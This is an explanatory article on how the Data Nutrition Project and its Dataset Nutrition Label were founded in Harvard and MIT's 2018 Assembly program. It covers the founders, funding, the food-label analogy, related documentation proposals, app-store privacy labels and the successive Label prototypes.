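# How the Data Nutrition Project was founded

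## The 2018 Assembly program and the team it brought together

The Data Nutrition Project is an American nonprofit whose main product, the Dataset Nutrition Label, is a standard summary of what a dataset contains and what to watch for when using it. People who build artificial intelligence systems can read the label before they use the data. The project began in the spring of 2018 in Assembly, a program in which professionals formed teams and built projects on technology policy problems. Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and the MIT Media Lab ran the program. Five participants wrote the project's founding paper, a draft of which is dated May 2018.

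### How a dataset shapes a model

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Suppose a bank wants a model to decide mortgage applications. It gathers old applications into a table, with one row for each applicant. Most columns hold facts such as income, savings and zip code, and the last column holds the loan officer's decision. During training, the program predicts the decision for a row, compares its prediction with the recorded decision, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers to make the next prediction closer. It does this without checking whether the officer was right. After many passes, its predictions mostly match the officers' decisions, and the bank can run it on new applicants. Computer scientists call this supervised learning.

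This is how a model picks up past bias. If officers used to refuse sound applicants from certain neighborhoods, those refusals appear in the last column as correct answers, and training pushes the model to repeat them. Deleting any column that records race would not necessarily help. In the founding paper, *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) point out that zip codes often stand in for race and that there are many other such proxies, some very hard for people to spot.

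Gaps in the data cause a different problem, because a model can fail often on an underrepresented group and still score well overall. If a face recognition dataset has 950 photographs of people with lighter skin and 50 of people with darker skin, a model that gets all of the 950 right and half of the 50 wrong still scores 97.5 percent. Fixing the remaining errors would raise the score by only 2.5 percentage points. Holland and colleagues cite skin shade bias in real facial recognition systems, which they attribute to unrepresentative data, along with gender bias in language translation. Kasia Chmielinski, one of the five authors, later told Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), who evaluated the fund behind Assembly, that none of the major dermatology datasets the project had assessed was representative in skin color.

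The person who trains the model may know none of this, because many developers work with found data, meaning datasets they came across, usually online, and did not collect themselves. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Kasia Chmielinski* (2023), Chmielinski gave the example of the Pima Indians Diabetes Database, which is often used to teach data science. Chmielinski complained that people keep using it without understanding that its numbers represent women's bodies.

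The Berkman Klein Center's *The “Dataset Nutrition Label Project” Tackles Dataset Health and Standards* (2019) sums up the project's premise with an old programmers' phrase, "garbage in, garbage out." Good data doesn't guarantee a good model, since a developer can still build a harmful one by asking it the wrong question. The team's argument was mostly about timing. According to Holland and colleagues, models often come under scrutiny only after developers have built and released them. A developer who finds a bias then has to go back to an earlier stage and loses the time already spent, and the model may already have hurt someone. The team wanted data practitioners (anyone who selects, prepares or analyzes datasets or builds models from them) to inspect the data first.

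### How Assembly worked

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard Law School professor and co-founder of the Berkman Klein Center, launched Assembly in 2017. He told *Forbes*, in an article excerpted in the center's *Inside The R&D Of AI Ethics* (2019), that big questions about technology and ethics had moved from universities to industry, and that companies often had better data than academics did. So he set out to recruit engineers and other professionals who might have sabbatical time saved up, and have them work on problems too big for any one company.

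The first round dealt with digital security. Participants took a three-week course at Harvard and then worked together for twelve weeks, according to an MIT text in I-Connect007's *MIT Media Lab to Participate in $27M Initiative on AI Ethics and Governance* (2017). For the second round, the organizers kept the twelve-week period but changed the subject to AI and its governance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Join Our 2018 AI Assembly Cohort!* (2017) advertised 15 to 20 places, with a deadline of July 31, 2017. The organizers wanted machine learning specialists and data scientists, as well as app developers, product managers, interface designers and people from communications.

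The program accepted 21 people. The Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2018 Assembly Cohort* lists them with their jobs. They included a data strategist at UNICEF, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, several Google employees and several doctoral students. Other official sources, including the Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2017–2018* (2020), give the number as 19. The later cohort list on Assembly's website leaves out Aaron Plasek, a history student at Columbia University, and Bogdana Rakova, a Samsung engineer whom the site lists as a mentor instead. The most likely explanation is that both left the cohort or changed roles after the announcement.

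The program started on January 22, 2018, with two weeks of design work and team building. The annual report mentions only a week-long design-thinking exercise, which may have been one of those two weeks. The Assembly members then took a course on the ethics and governance of AI with students from Harvard Law School and MIT. Zittrain taught it with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. The topics in Assembly's *2018 Class* include algorithmic decision making, the explanation of machine learning, discrimination, and the balance between regulation and innovation.

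In the third part, the teams spent twelve weeks building their projects. If this part directly followed the first two parts, it ended around April 30, which fits the May date on the founding paper. At the end, each team presented its work to an advisory board drawn from universities, companies and civil liberties groups.

Members of the 2018 Assembly program seem to have formed teams mostly by talking to each other. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Inside the R&D of AI ethics*, they divided themselves into smaller teams and settled on their topics, a process that Chmielinski called "controlled chaos." The Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Assembly announces 2021 Assembly Fellowship cohort* (2021) comes closest to explaining why this particular team formed, citing an overlapping interest in data governance and in the harm that poor training data does. That account was written three years afterward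 and leaves out who proposed what, but it suggests that the members chose the problem themselves rather than being assigned it.

The 2018 cohort finished six projects, including a playbook for cities that want to buy or build AI technology. Another project, EqualAIs, came from a team worried about the unregulated use of facial recognition. They made what the Berkman Klein Center's *Assembly Project Fellowship Showcase* (2021) describes as a digital mask for photos, to keep software from recognizing the people in them. EqualAIs gave the public a defense against existing systems, while the Data Nutrition Project tried to help the people who build AI systems, on the assumption that they would rather do better if someone made it easy. Both projects outlived the program, and both teams returned for a further Assembly fellowship in 2021.

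### Who paid

Assembly's 2018 round was part of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative (the Initiative), a philanthropic fund that operated from 2017 to 2022. The Initiative had raised $26 million by 2017, according to an evaluation by Etulain and colleagues. Luminate, a philanthropic organization founded by The Omidyar Group, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation $1 million. The January 2017 announcement put the fund at $27 million, but the four contributions listed in the evaluation add up to $26 million, so the lower figure is safer. The Miami Foundation managed the money.

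The Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab, the fund's two anchor institutions, received five awards totaling $14,482,436, a little over 60 percent of the roughly $23 million that the Initiative gave out. These awards paid for new and existing in-house projects. Assembly was one of the two centers' joint programs, so its funding very probably came from these awards rather than from the smaller grants to outside groups. Employers or participants may also have paid some of the cost, if people came on saved-up leave as Zittrain had hoped.

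In their proposal for the Initiative, the two centers described a disconnect between the experts who design AI systems and the people who understand what those systems do to society. Assembly was one attempt to bring the two groups together. Tim Hwang, whom the steering committee hired to direct the Initiative, is also listed as an Assembly mentor for 2018.

### The five authors

Kasia Chmielinski was working as a technologist at the US Digital Service, a White House unit that improves the government's software. Before that they had led product and partnerships for Scratch, a children's programming platform at the MIT Media Lab, so they knew how to run a product team. They had started at Google, then joined the founding team of ZestFinance, a startup that used large-scale algorithms to predict credit risk. That work gave them perhaps the most direct experience, among the five, of problems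 like the mortgage one, where a model built on old records helps decide what happens to a person.

Sarah Holland was a public policy manager at Google, where she handled consumer privacy, data and AI issues in the United States. She had earlier spent six years as a senior adviser to Senator Mark Pryor and had been lead negotiator on internet accessibility and consumer protection bills, three of which became law. This background was useful to a team that wanted to borrow an idea from food regulation. The founding paper's title page lists Holland, the first author, and Chmielinski under Assembly rather than their employers.

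Ahmed Hosny was a data scientist and web developer at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Harvard Medical School, where he used deep learning, a form of machine learning, to extract information from medical images. He had trained as an architect and worked for building firms in Beijing and Shanghai. He could analyze a dataset and build the web page that displayed the results, both of which the prototype would require.

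Sarah Newman, an artist with degrees in philosophy and imaging arts, was a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center and a creative researcher at metaLAB, a Harvard group that works across art and technology. Newman's installations and photographs dealt with technology's place in culture and, by 2018, with AI in particular. Newman used art for education and critique, and so had thought about audiences in a way that engineers often have not. This experience was relevant to designing a label, which has to make sense to people in a hurry.

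Josh Joseph had a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics from MIT and more than ten years of experience in machine learning, most of it in finance. He had co-founded an automated trading company and had examined the technology of over a hundred hedge funds for an investor, so judging whether other people's models could be trusted was already a large part of his work.

Joseph's affiliation differs between sources, mostly because they were written at different times. The cohort announcement, written before the program opened in January 2018, lists him as chief science officer of Alpha Features. The May 2018 paper lists him at 33x.ai. Assembly's cohort page, which is undated but describes Alpha Features as a past job, lists him as a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. The same page also lists him on the advisory board, under the MIT Quest for Intelligence.

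### Who counts as a founder

Five people signed the paper, but their names do not match the project's later lists of members. The difficult case is Matt Taylor, a software engineer on the Scratch team at the Media Lab, where Chmielinski had also worked. Taylor belonged to the 2018 cohort but is not an author of the paper, though he is listed first among the cohort members and advisers thanked in it.

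| Person | Founding paper, May 2018 | Project team, January 2021 | Project website, September 2024 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasia Chmielinski | Author, equal contributor | Member | Project lead |
| Sarah Holland | Author, equal contributor | Not listed | Former member, research and public policy |
| Ahmed Hosny | Author, equal contributor | Not listed | Former member, data science |
| Sarah Newman | Author | Member | Research lead |
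| Josh Joseph | Author | Member | Former member, AI research |
| Matt Taylor | Thanked | Member | Data science and workshops |

The Berkman Klein Center's 2021 team list, which includes Taylor and omits Holland and Hosny, has caused some of the confusion about who founded the project. The list must show who was working on the project in 2021, because two others on it, Kemi Thomas and Jessica Yurkofsky, were not in the 2018 cohort. But it appears directly below a statement that Assembly fellows created the project in 2018, so readers could mistake the people listed for the founders.

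The website of another project, ai-in-the-loop, provides better evidence about Taylor. The project aimed to bring together technologists and community activists, and its page names Taylor, Jonnie Penn, Kathy Pham and David Colby Reed, all members of the 2018 Assembly cohort. The page is undated and does not mention Assembly, but Penn's biography there refers to 2018 as in the future, and four cohort members on one project looks very much like an Assembly team. Pham is also among the people thanked in the Label paper. Taylor was probably a friendly colleague on another team that spring who gave advice and joined the Data Nutrition Project later. He could have worked on both projects at once, but nothing in the Label paper suggests this.

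How the five divided the work is harder to establish. Asterisks on the title page give Holland, Hosny and Chmielinski equal credit, and a separate mark links the project's contact address to Chmielinski. The Data Nutrition Project's website lists roles that fit their careers, with Holland in policy, Hosny in data science and Joseph in AI research. But those roles may describe later work, and they don't show who first thought of giving datasets a label like the ones on food.

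The five authors are best described as the project's founders, and Taylor as someone who joined later. If founding means setting up the nonprofit, the list of founders could be different, because by 2021 Holland and Hosny were no longer on the team and Taylor was.

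## Why the founders chose the food label as their model

The Assembly team focused narrowly on how someone who comes across a dataset can quickly judge whether to build on it. In an article for Consumer Reports about the Data Nutrition Project, Chmielinski described searching online for lists of last names out of curiosity about how surnames are distributed in the United States. The search led to government sites, machine learning sites and collections of benchmark data, but Chmielinski had no good way to tell whether to use what was there. Chmielinski wrote that data had become trivial to find, but its quality was "nearly impossible" to assess.

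Part of the difficulty is the file format. People usually exchange tables as comma-separated values, a plain text format with one line for each row. Almost any program can open these files, but the format has no standard place for notes on how to interpret the columns. A column headed "income" could hold monthly or yearly figures, before or after tax. Holland and colleagues say this may be the format's biggest drawback. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, had recommended a solution in 2015, but it had not caught on widely.

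Data practitioners therefore had to investigate each file themselves, mostly without guidance. In an anonymous online survey by the team, 47 percent of respondents said they did some analysis of the data before building a model. But 74 percent said their organizations had no explicit best practices for it, and 59 percent relied mainly on experience and what they had taught themselves from tutorials, blogs and similar sources. The survey was small and leaned toward Americans and Europeans in private companies, as the team admitted, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

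### An idea over leftover food

The team members often skipped meals during the program and snacked on food left around the building. In Chmielinski's account, written about three years later, they were eating these leftovers and discussing found data when they began talking about the Nutrition Facts label and how it had shaped their own habits. They noticed that the label affected them even when it was missing, because they sometimes paused before eating something without one.

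Chmielinski does not say who first brought up food labels, but the idea must have come early. By March 2018, about two months into the program, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) already mentioned a "Data Nutrition Label" idea that a group at the MIT Media Lab had recently publicized. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022) date the start of the work even earlier, to late 2017, in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*. Either that date is approximate or some members had begun thinking about the problem before they met at Harvard.

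People's hesitation over unlabeled food suggested two purposes for the Label. A data practitioner could read it to decide whether to use a dataset, and people who got used to labels might come to expect disclosure and grow wary of data without it. Holland and colleagues hoped that practitioners would form a habit of questioning all datasets, labeled or not, and that publishers would respond by making their own labels. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Dataset Nutrition Label Project* likewise describes the aim as a recognizable label that improves how the industry behaves.

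The cultural purpose is much harder to achieve. One good label is useful to whoever reads it, but a missing label makes people hesitate only when most similar products have labels. Packaged food reached that point because Congress required labels. In 2018 hardly any datasets had them, so nobody had reason to be suspicious of a dataset without one. Five years later Chmielinski told Stanford PACS that "we're in the wild west of data" and was collecting examples of "zombie datasets," which people keep reusing despite the damage they do.

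### The precedents in the 2018 paper

Holland and colleagues looked at labels on drugs, appliances and hazardous materials, but drew most on food labels. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required a standard Nutrition Facts label on certain foods. The label compares a food's contents with a "Daily Value," a benchmark for a day's diet, so that a shopper can judge the food in the store.

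The founders had figures suggesting that the food label worked. More than 80 percent of consumers said they looked at the label when deciding what to buy or eat, and only 4 percent said they never used it, according to a 2006 article with data from the International Food Information Council. In a 1995 survey by the Food Marketing Institute, a trade association for food retailers, about a third of consumers said they had stopped buying a food because of what they read on the label. Both sources relied on consumers' own reports, and someone who had given up a single product would count toward that third.

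The founders considered most of the research on food labels favorable, though they acknowledged that some researchers doubted whether the benefits justified the costs. They also noted that the research dealt mainly with shoppers and included little on how food companies had responded. It therefore offered less support for the cultural purpose, which depends on data publishers changing what they do.

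Their next precedent was the Privacy Nutrition Label, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft presented in 2009. It condensed a website's privacy policy into a standard table. Carnegie Mellon University's *Read the Label* describes how the designers studied the literature on food labels, then tested several drafts in focus groups and the laboratory. According to an abstract in the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Advisory Board Member Lorrie Cranor Submits CUPS Reports to FTC*, their final online study had 789 participants and compared the table and two shorter versions with full-length and layered policies. Readers found information faster and more accurately with the label, and enjoyed it more.

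This study was better evidence than the food surveys in one respect, because the researchers measured how people performed instead of asking them to recall their habits. It was also closer to the founders' own situation, because no law required the label. The participants read what the researchers gave them, though, so the tests could show that the label was clear but not whether anyone would look for it when choosing a website. Patrick Gage Kelley, the study's lead author, gave the Data Nutrition Project feedback on its paper.

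Ranking Facts, a web-based system from 2018, was the closest technical precedent. It generates a "nutritional label" for an algorithm that ranks or scores things, made up of small displays on the ranking's transparency, fairness, stability and diversity. Its developers demonstrated it on college rankings, criminal risk assessment and financial services. This range suggested to the founders that a label could work across many subjects, including AI. These demonstrations showed that the software runs on different data, but not that people make better decisions with it.

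### Datasheets and data statements

Other researchers were working on dataset documentation in the same months. Gebru and colleagues took their model from electronics, where a component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They proposed that every dataset have one too. They had noticed the same effect in electronics that the Assembly team noticed with food, and wrote in their first draft that a hardware builder "would never buy a component that does not have a datasheet."

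*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) covers only datasets of speech and writing. A data statement describes the people whose language a dataset contains and the people who annotated it, including their age, gender, ethnicity and native language. Bender and Friedman estimated that writing one takes no more than two to three hours once the information is at hand, and they listed the nutrition label among the parallel proposals.

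| | Dataset Nutrition Label (2018) | Datasheet | Data statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | Anyone, including outsiders | The dataset's creators | The dataset's creators, with a short version by researchers who reuse it |
| Form | Interactive web page made of modules | Written answers to a list of questions | Descriptions under set headings, plus a summary of 60 to 100 words |
| What software computes | Some modules, such as summary statistics | Nothing | Nothing |

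The table shows why a team worried about found data would want something other than a questionnaire. The person who finds a dataset often cannot reach its creators, but software can still count the missing values and plot the distributions. Gebru and colleagues, by contrast, ruled out automation in a 2020 revision because they wanted creators to reflect on their choices while answering, early enough to change how they collected the data.

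Software cannot determine from a table whether the people in it gave consent or why certain groups are absent. A datasheet includes questions about both, but its long written answers are hard to compare quickly across several datasets. The founders called their approach complementary to the other two and later took many of the Label's questions directly from the datasheet. The datasheet has been popular among researchers, and *Datasheets for Datasets* had more than 2,000 citations by the time of *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025).

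### Where the comparison with food is weak

The food label is compulsory, and the Food and Drug Administration enforces the rules, but nobody has to label a dataset. Publishers with the worst data have the least reason to volunteer. Even conscientious publishers may hold back. Gebru and colleagues warned in 2018 that added detail could expose an organization to legal or public relations risks, or give away information that helps it compete. But they also noted that a small organization could use a datasheet to stand out as more open than its larger rivals.

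A mandate would bring its own problems. Bender and Friedman imagined a future in which the main professional association for their field requires a data statement with every paper. In that future, the number of papers from underrepresented regions falls, because the association rejects papers without review if their statements are missing or incomplete. Researchers also create fewer new datasets, because copying an old dataset's statement is easier. The scenario is hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible. They recommended wide voluntary use before any standard.

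Food labels also depend on agreed units. A gram of sugar is the same in any product, and the government can revise the format for everyone at once. The 2020 version added a line for added sugars and dropped calories from fat, according to Project DISCO, a technology industry blog. Data has few agreed units. In the sample behind the first Label, 5.2 percent of the cells were empty, and whether that matters depends on which cells are empty and why.

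The 2018 Label's closest equivalent to a Daily Value was ground truth data, an outside dataset such as the US Census used as a benchmark. Holland and colleagues conceded that a flawed benchmark could make the comparison useless or even harmful. They suggested labeling the benchmark datasets too, which helps people spot errors, but someone must still decide which benchmark to trust. Food labels have a milder form of this problem, since research they cited found that the Daily Value confused shoppers.

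Food and dataset labels also differ in whom a bad choice harms. A shopper who ignores the label mostly risks their own health, while a developer who ignores a dataset's flaws may never meet the people the model treats unfairly, so self-interest is a weaker motive for developers. The founders were counting on developers' goodwill. They had some grounds for this, because practitioners who gave feedback on the first Label told them that many data scientists want to do the right thing but lack the time, the expertise or a suitable tool.

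### What happened when app stores tried it

Apple added privacy labels to its app store in 2020 and Google followed in 2022, according to *Which Code Statements Implement Privacy Behaviors in Android Applications?* (2025). These labels are the best available test of whether a food-style label works for digital products, and the results have been poor.

Lorrie Cranor, who helped design the 2009 privacy label, reviewed the early evidence in Communications of the ACM. She and her colleagues watched 12 iPhone app developers fill in privacy labels for their own apps. Even those trying to be accurate made mistakes, often because they did not know what data the ready-made code in their apps was collecting. The researchers then interviewed 24 iPhone users, more than a year after the labels came out, and most did not know the labels existed. Cranor judged the food label a success but reported that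 it had only a modest effect on what people eat and that those already interested in nutrition benefited most. She added that journalists can use labels to expose unhealthy products, which helps people who never read one.

Google's labels have done poorly in recent checks. In *PrivPRISM*, Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026) compared them with the developers' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 53 percent of 7,770 popular games and 61 percent of 1,711 other apps. They also searched the games' code for possible access to sensitive data such as location. The privacy policies covered 66.8 percent of the possible access they found, and the labels only 36.4 percent. An earlier study they cite observed nearly 5,000 Android apps in operation and found that 81 percent misrepresented their data practices.

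Khatun, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, report an even higher number, with at least one inconsistency between label and policy in over 90 percent of 6,051 apps. But they made 28 comparisons per app and used a language model to read the policies, so if the model misread one item in twenty at random, about three-quarters of perfectly consistent apps would still show a mismatch. Their finding that about a third of all disclosures disagree is more informative. Most mismatches came from labels that left out something in the policy, and *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) reports the same pattern in 2,047 apps.

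The app labels fail largely because developers fill them in themselves and nobody systematically checks the results. Cranor proposed that software generate most of the label and that the app stores verify it. The Data Nutrition Project had already done some of this in 2018, when software computed part of its Label from the dataset itself. That protects the statistics, but a publisher could still give a misleading account of where the data came from.

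### Allergen warnings

The most serious objection to the analogy is that nobody can call a dataset healthy without knowing its use. Bender and Friedman give a hypothetical case in which a hospital in the American Midwest helps build a system that scans Twitter for signs of infectious disease. It works well there, so a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The results are useless because one component, trained on edited American and British English, discards most of the local tweets as "not English."

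Chmielinski and colleagues came to accept that a single static label could not serve everyone who might use a dataset. Practitioners had told the team that they usually start with a particular question and want to know about problems that affect it. The team therefore redesigned the Label so that readers choose an intended use and see the relevant alerts. Chmielinski compared the new version to warnings about gluten or allergens, rather than to a plain list of ingredients. The Label for a dataset on evictions in New York City, for example, includes an alert that some counts of housing units are estimates, with instructions for finding and removing them.

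The allergen comparison is better than the original one, because peanuts are also harmless to most people and dangerous to a few. There is also some evidence that readers like warnings. In *Beyond Privacy Labels*, Shiri, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed ten people Google's privacy label with various kinds of added information, and some particularly liked color-coded risk ratings. One said they would rule out an app that had a lot of red next to financial information. But a study of ten people recruited through personal connections can't settle whether readers in general like warnings, and some participants doubted the volunteers who had produced the ratings.

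Food regulators can work from a short list of common allergens, but a dataset has endless possible uses. Someone has to think of a use before the Label can include a warning about it. Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledged that harms from uses they had not listed could go unnoticed. They also worried that a future version might let a publisher "ethics-wash" a dataset, using the Label to make data with known problems look respectable.

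## Building the first label in four months

The team posted its paper online on May 9, 2018, a little over fifteen weeks after the Assembly program opened. In the Data Nutrition Project article for Consumer Reports, Chmielinski called this a "rapid 4-month build." According to the paper's reference list, the team last looked at two web standards on April 17, so it was probably still writing about three weeks before posting the paper.

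The team's survey of data practitioners had suggested that most worked without formal guidance. Holland and colleagues do not give the number of respondents, so the results are hard to judge. If 50 people chosen at random had answered, the finding that 47 percent analyzed their data before building a model could easily be off by 14 points in either direction. With 400, it could be off by about 5.

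The respondents were not a random sample, and the team recommended a more rigorous survey. The team also wrote that its own survey showed "widespread interest" in improving data analysis. The percentages it published don't support this, because they cover what respondents did and how they had learned to do it, not what they wanted.

### Keeping the work small

The team limited the first Label to tables with fewer than 10,000 rows. A web browser could calculate simple statistics for tables ten times that size, but they wanted a narrow scope so that they could analyze the data in more depth. The paper's main examples of harm from bad data are facial recognition and language translation, which developers train on images and text. Because the team worked only with tables, most of the Label would not have worked on either kind of dataset.

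The team also divided the Label into modules, so that people could leave out any that did not suit their data. This way, the team did not have to agree on one list of contents for every dataset.

The team wanted its example to use data about people, from an organization that knew the data well and would answer questions. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, gave them access to Dollars for Docs, its database of payments from drug and medical device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals. ProPublica's help allowed the team to fill in every module, but it also made the test easier than it would have been with data they had found on their own.

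The team planned two web applications, a label maker and a label viewer. In the label maker, a user would choose modules for a dataset, and the software would fill in as many fields as it could and flag the ones a person had to complete. The label viewer would display the result. The Label is a JSON file, a text format that both people and programs can read. On screen, the prototype looked like a food label, with black type on white under the heading "Dataset Facts."

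### The seven modules

Holland and colleagues rated each module on how much manual work and technical skill it takes and how much of the underlying data it exposes.

| Module | Contents | Manual work | Technical skill | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File name, format, size, license, dates, share of missing cells | High | Low | Low |
| Provenance | Source and author of the data, with contact details | High | Low | Low |
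| Variables | A description of each column | High | Low | Medium |
| Statistics | Most and least frequent entries, minimum, maximum, median, mean | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Pair Plots | Charts comparing any two columns | Low | Medium | High |
| Probabilistic Model | Synthetic data from a statistical model of the table | Medium | High | High |
| Ground Truth Correlations | Comparisons with outside data, such as the US Census | Medium | Medium | High |

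These ratings are awkward for owners of confidential data, because the modules that reveal the least have to be written by hand. Software can produce Statistics and Pair Plots almost by itself, but an outsider could in theory use the distributions in them to work out roughly what the dataset contains.

The team required only the Metadata module, which it considered the absolute minimum. The choice of other modules depended on the information available, the effort people were willing to make and the privacy of the data. A longer list of requirements would have excluded some datasets, because a hospital, for example, might have to withhold Pair Plots of its patient records. But the rule also let a publisher issue a valid Label with little more than the file's name, size, license and share of empty cells, and nothing about bias.

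### The Dollars for Docs prototype

The payment records came from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services and cover August 2013 to December 2015. ProPublica had cleaned them up, giving each drug, device and manufacturer one standard name. The team built the prototype on 500 rows with 18 columns.

The column descriptions in the Variables and Metadata modules could keep people from overestimating how much doctors received. In the original records, one payment could relate to as many as five products. ProPublica gave each product its own row so that people could add up payments by drug. If each row repeats the full amount, anyone who adds up the whole column will count some payments more than once.

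In the Statistics module, the most frequent product is Xarelto, a blood thinner, with 200 of the 500 rows. The least frequent is Aciphex, a heartburn drug, with one. A model trained on these rows would have many examples of Xarelto payments but could learn almost nothing about Aciphex. The sample covers just 15 products from four companies, though, so Xarelto's large share is weak evidence about drug marketing nationwide.

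Other figures in this module matter just as much, although the paper does not discuss them. The median payment is $14 and the mean is $134.21, so a few large payments pull up the average. Payment amounts are missing from 9.4 percent of rows, compared with 5.2 percent of cells in the whole table. The program year is 2014 in every row that has one, but the Metadata module lists a range from 2013 to 2015. That module combines the row count of the sample with the dates of the full database, so a reader who looked only at the compulsory part of the Label would get the wrong period.

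With Pair Plots, a reader chooses two columns from menus. When the authors compared the recipient's state with the payment amount, California and New York stood out for high spending. Both states have many residents, so the authors expected a practitioner to adjust for population before looking for anything unusual.

For the Probabilistic Model, the team used BayesDB, an open-source program from MIT, and got advice from its developers. BayesDB infers a statistical model of how the columns in a table depend on each other, then uses it to generate synthetic rows that follow the same patterns. Etulain, Barry and Horváth list BayesDB among the products that the Initiative helped develop, so the same fund supported both projects.

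This is meant to help with drugs with few real rows. The team picked an underrepresented drug and had the program estimate how likely payments for it were in each state. In the estimates, the top states were mostly the same from drug to drug, except that New Jersey was likely to receive much more money for Xarelto. When a drug has only a row or two, such estimates must be based largely on patterns from other drugs. The team treated them as a reason to investigate further, and does not report checking them against the full database.

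### Total payments and payments per person

The Ground Truth Correlations module compares the payments with the 2010 Census to look for links with race and other demographics. It adds up the payments in each zip code and calculates the Pearson correlation between these sums and a demographic measure, such as the share of white residents.

A Pearson correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Call the two numbers for each zip code *x* and *y*, and their averages x̄ and ȳ. Then:

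r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The top of the fraction is positive if zip codes that are above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other, and negative if they tend to be below average on the other. Dividing by the bottom keeps the result between −1 and 1. A result of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship.

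The answer can depend heavily on whether *y* is total payments or payments per person. The zip codes in this example are invented:

| Invented zip code | Residents | Rural share | Total payments | Payments per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 0% | $100,000 | $2 |
| B | 20,000 | 50% | $60,000 | $3 |
| C | 5,000 | 100% | $20,000 | $4 |

From A to C, total payments fall by $40,000 at each step, so their correlation with rural share is −1. Payments per person rise by $1 at each step, so their correlation with rural share is 1. Both results are correct. Doctors in the rural zip code receive less money in total because few people live there, but more per resident.

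Holland and colleagues describe their results confusingly on this point. They report negative correlations with demographics for total payments and positive ones for spending per person. They then report a slight positive correlation between payments and white zip codes and a slight negative one for rural zip codes, and write that the per-person figures show "similar overall trends." If the signs changed, the trends were not similar. Holland and colleagues kept the same wording when they later published the work as a book chapter.

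The source of the zip codes is also unclear. None of the prototype's 18 columns contains them, so the team presumably took them from elsewhere in ProPublica's data. The locations in the table are business addresses, so even a strong correlation would describe the neighborhoods around doctors' offices and hospitals, whose residents may differ from the patients who go there.

### The limits the team admitted

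Besides the risk of a flawed benchmark, Holland and colleagues acknowledged that practitioners could read a Label and still miss bias in the data, for example if the data contained an unfamiliar proxy for race. They hoped that other researchers would develop tools for finding proxies and that the team could add these tools to the Label as modules.

The automatic modules also depend on someone knowing what each column means. If a dataset's zip codes appear under the heading "geographic area," software may not recognize them, and an expert would have to identify them. Only insiders can open confidential data, so an insider has to describe it, and that person may have reasons to make it look good. The authors suggested using the Provenance module to disclose who made the Label and how they were connected to the dataset.

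They did not settle who would write Labels in the long run or keep them up to date. One idea was a central archive where people could search for both datasets and Labels. Publishers would put a symbol on their websites, similar to the CE mark on products sold in Europe, that linked to the Label in the archive.

### Use cases and alerts in 2020

After feedback from practitioners, Chmielinski and colleagues organized the second generation of the Label around intended uses and divided it into three panes. The Overview gives quick facts, including nine badges that show, for example, whether the data describes people and whether it has had an ethical review. In the Use Cases & Alerts pane, the reader picks a use and then a prediction, such as diagnosing a skin lesion from a picture, and sees the relevant warnings. The Dataset Info pane contains longer written answers, like those in a datasheet.

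The alerts are color-coded by whether a user can fix a problem, not by how much harm it could do. According to the project's FAQ, red marks a problem with no known remedy, such as missing data, and yellow marks one that a user can deal with, such as a license restriction. Green marks information that needs no action.

The team worked with dataset owners and other experts to write the use cases and alerts for the first of these Labels. They chose state-level figures from The Atlantic's COVID Tracking Project, eviction and housing complaint data for New York City, and two collections of melanoma images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The COVID figures kept changing, so a Label could soon go out of date. The team dated each Label and argued that most of its content would stay valid as long as the columns and use cases didn't change.

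The new Label was more relevant to its readers, but it dropped the quantitative modules, which had been one of the Label's main advantages over a datasheet. The team planned to bring some of them back later.

### The third generation and the skin cancer datasets

The Data Nutrition Project dates the third generation of its Label to 2022. Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* describes a one-page Label with four panes that shows high-risk uses alongside intended ones. Another pane covers inference risks, or ways that conclusions drawn from the data could be wrong. The team also developed the Label Maker, an online form for creating Labels, and planned to release a test version in early 2023.

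The best-documented Labels are for dermatology, where the project worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Etulain and colleagues quote Chmielinski on the lack of representative skin colors in the major dermatology datasets, but they don't list the datasets or give numbers. *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) gives much more detail about one dataset, SLICE-3D, which has more than 400,000 pictures of skin lesions cropped from full-body photographs taken at seven dermatology centers.

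To make the Label, they answered about 60 questions in the Label Maker, using published information and correspondence with the people who had assembled the dataset. Two dermatologists with experience in AI research reviewed the draft. The authors revised it, and the Data Nutrition Project approved the final version.

According to the completed Label, SLICE-3D has no information on skin tone, a large imbalance between benign and malignant lesions, and no examples of some rare cancers, such as Merkel cell carcinoma. Li and colleagues consider the dataset suitable for training software that decides which patients need a closer look. They advise against using it to diagnose rare lesions, or for models that doctors will use on people with darker skin.

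The shared format also makes it easier to compare datasets. The 2020 ISIC dataset, which also has a Label, contains over 30,000 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. It is better suited to software for dermatologists, while the blurrier SLICE-3D pictures are closer to what patients might send from their phones.

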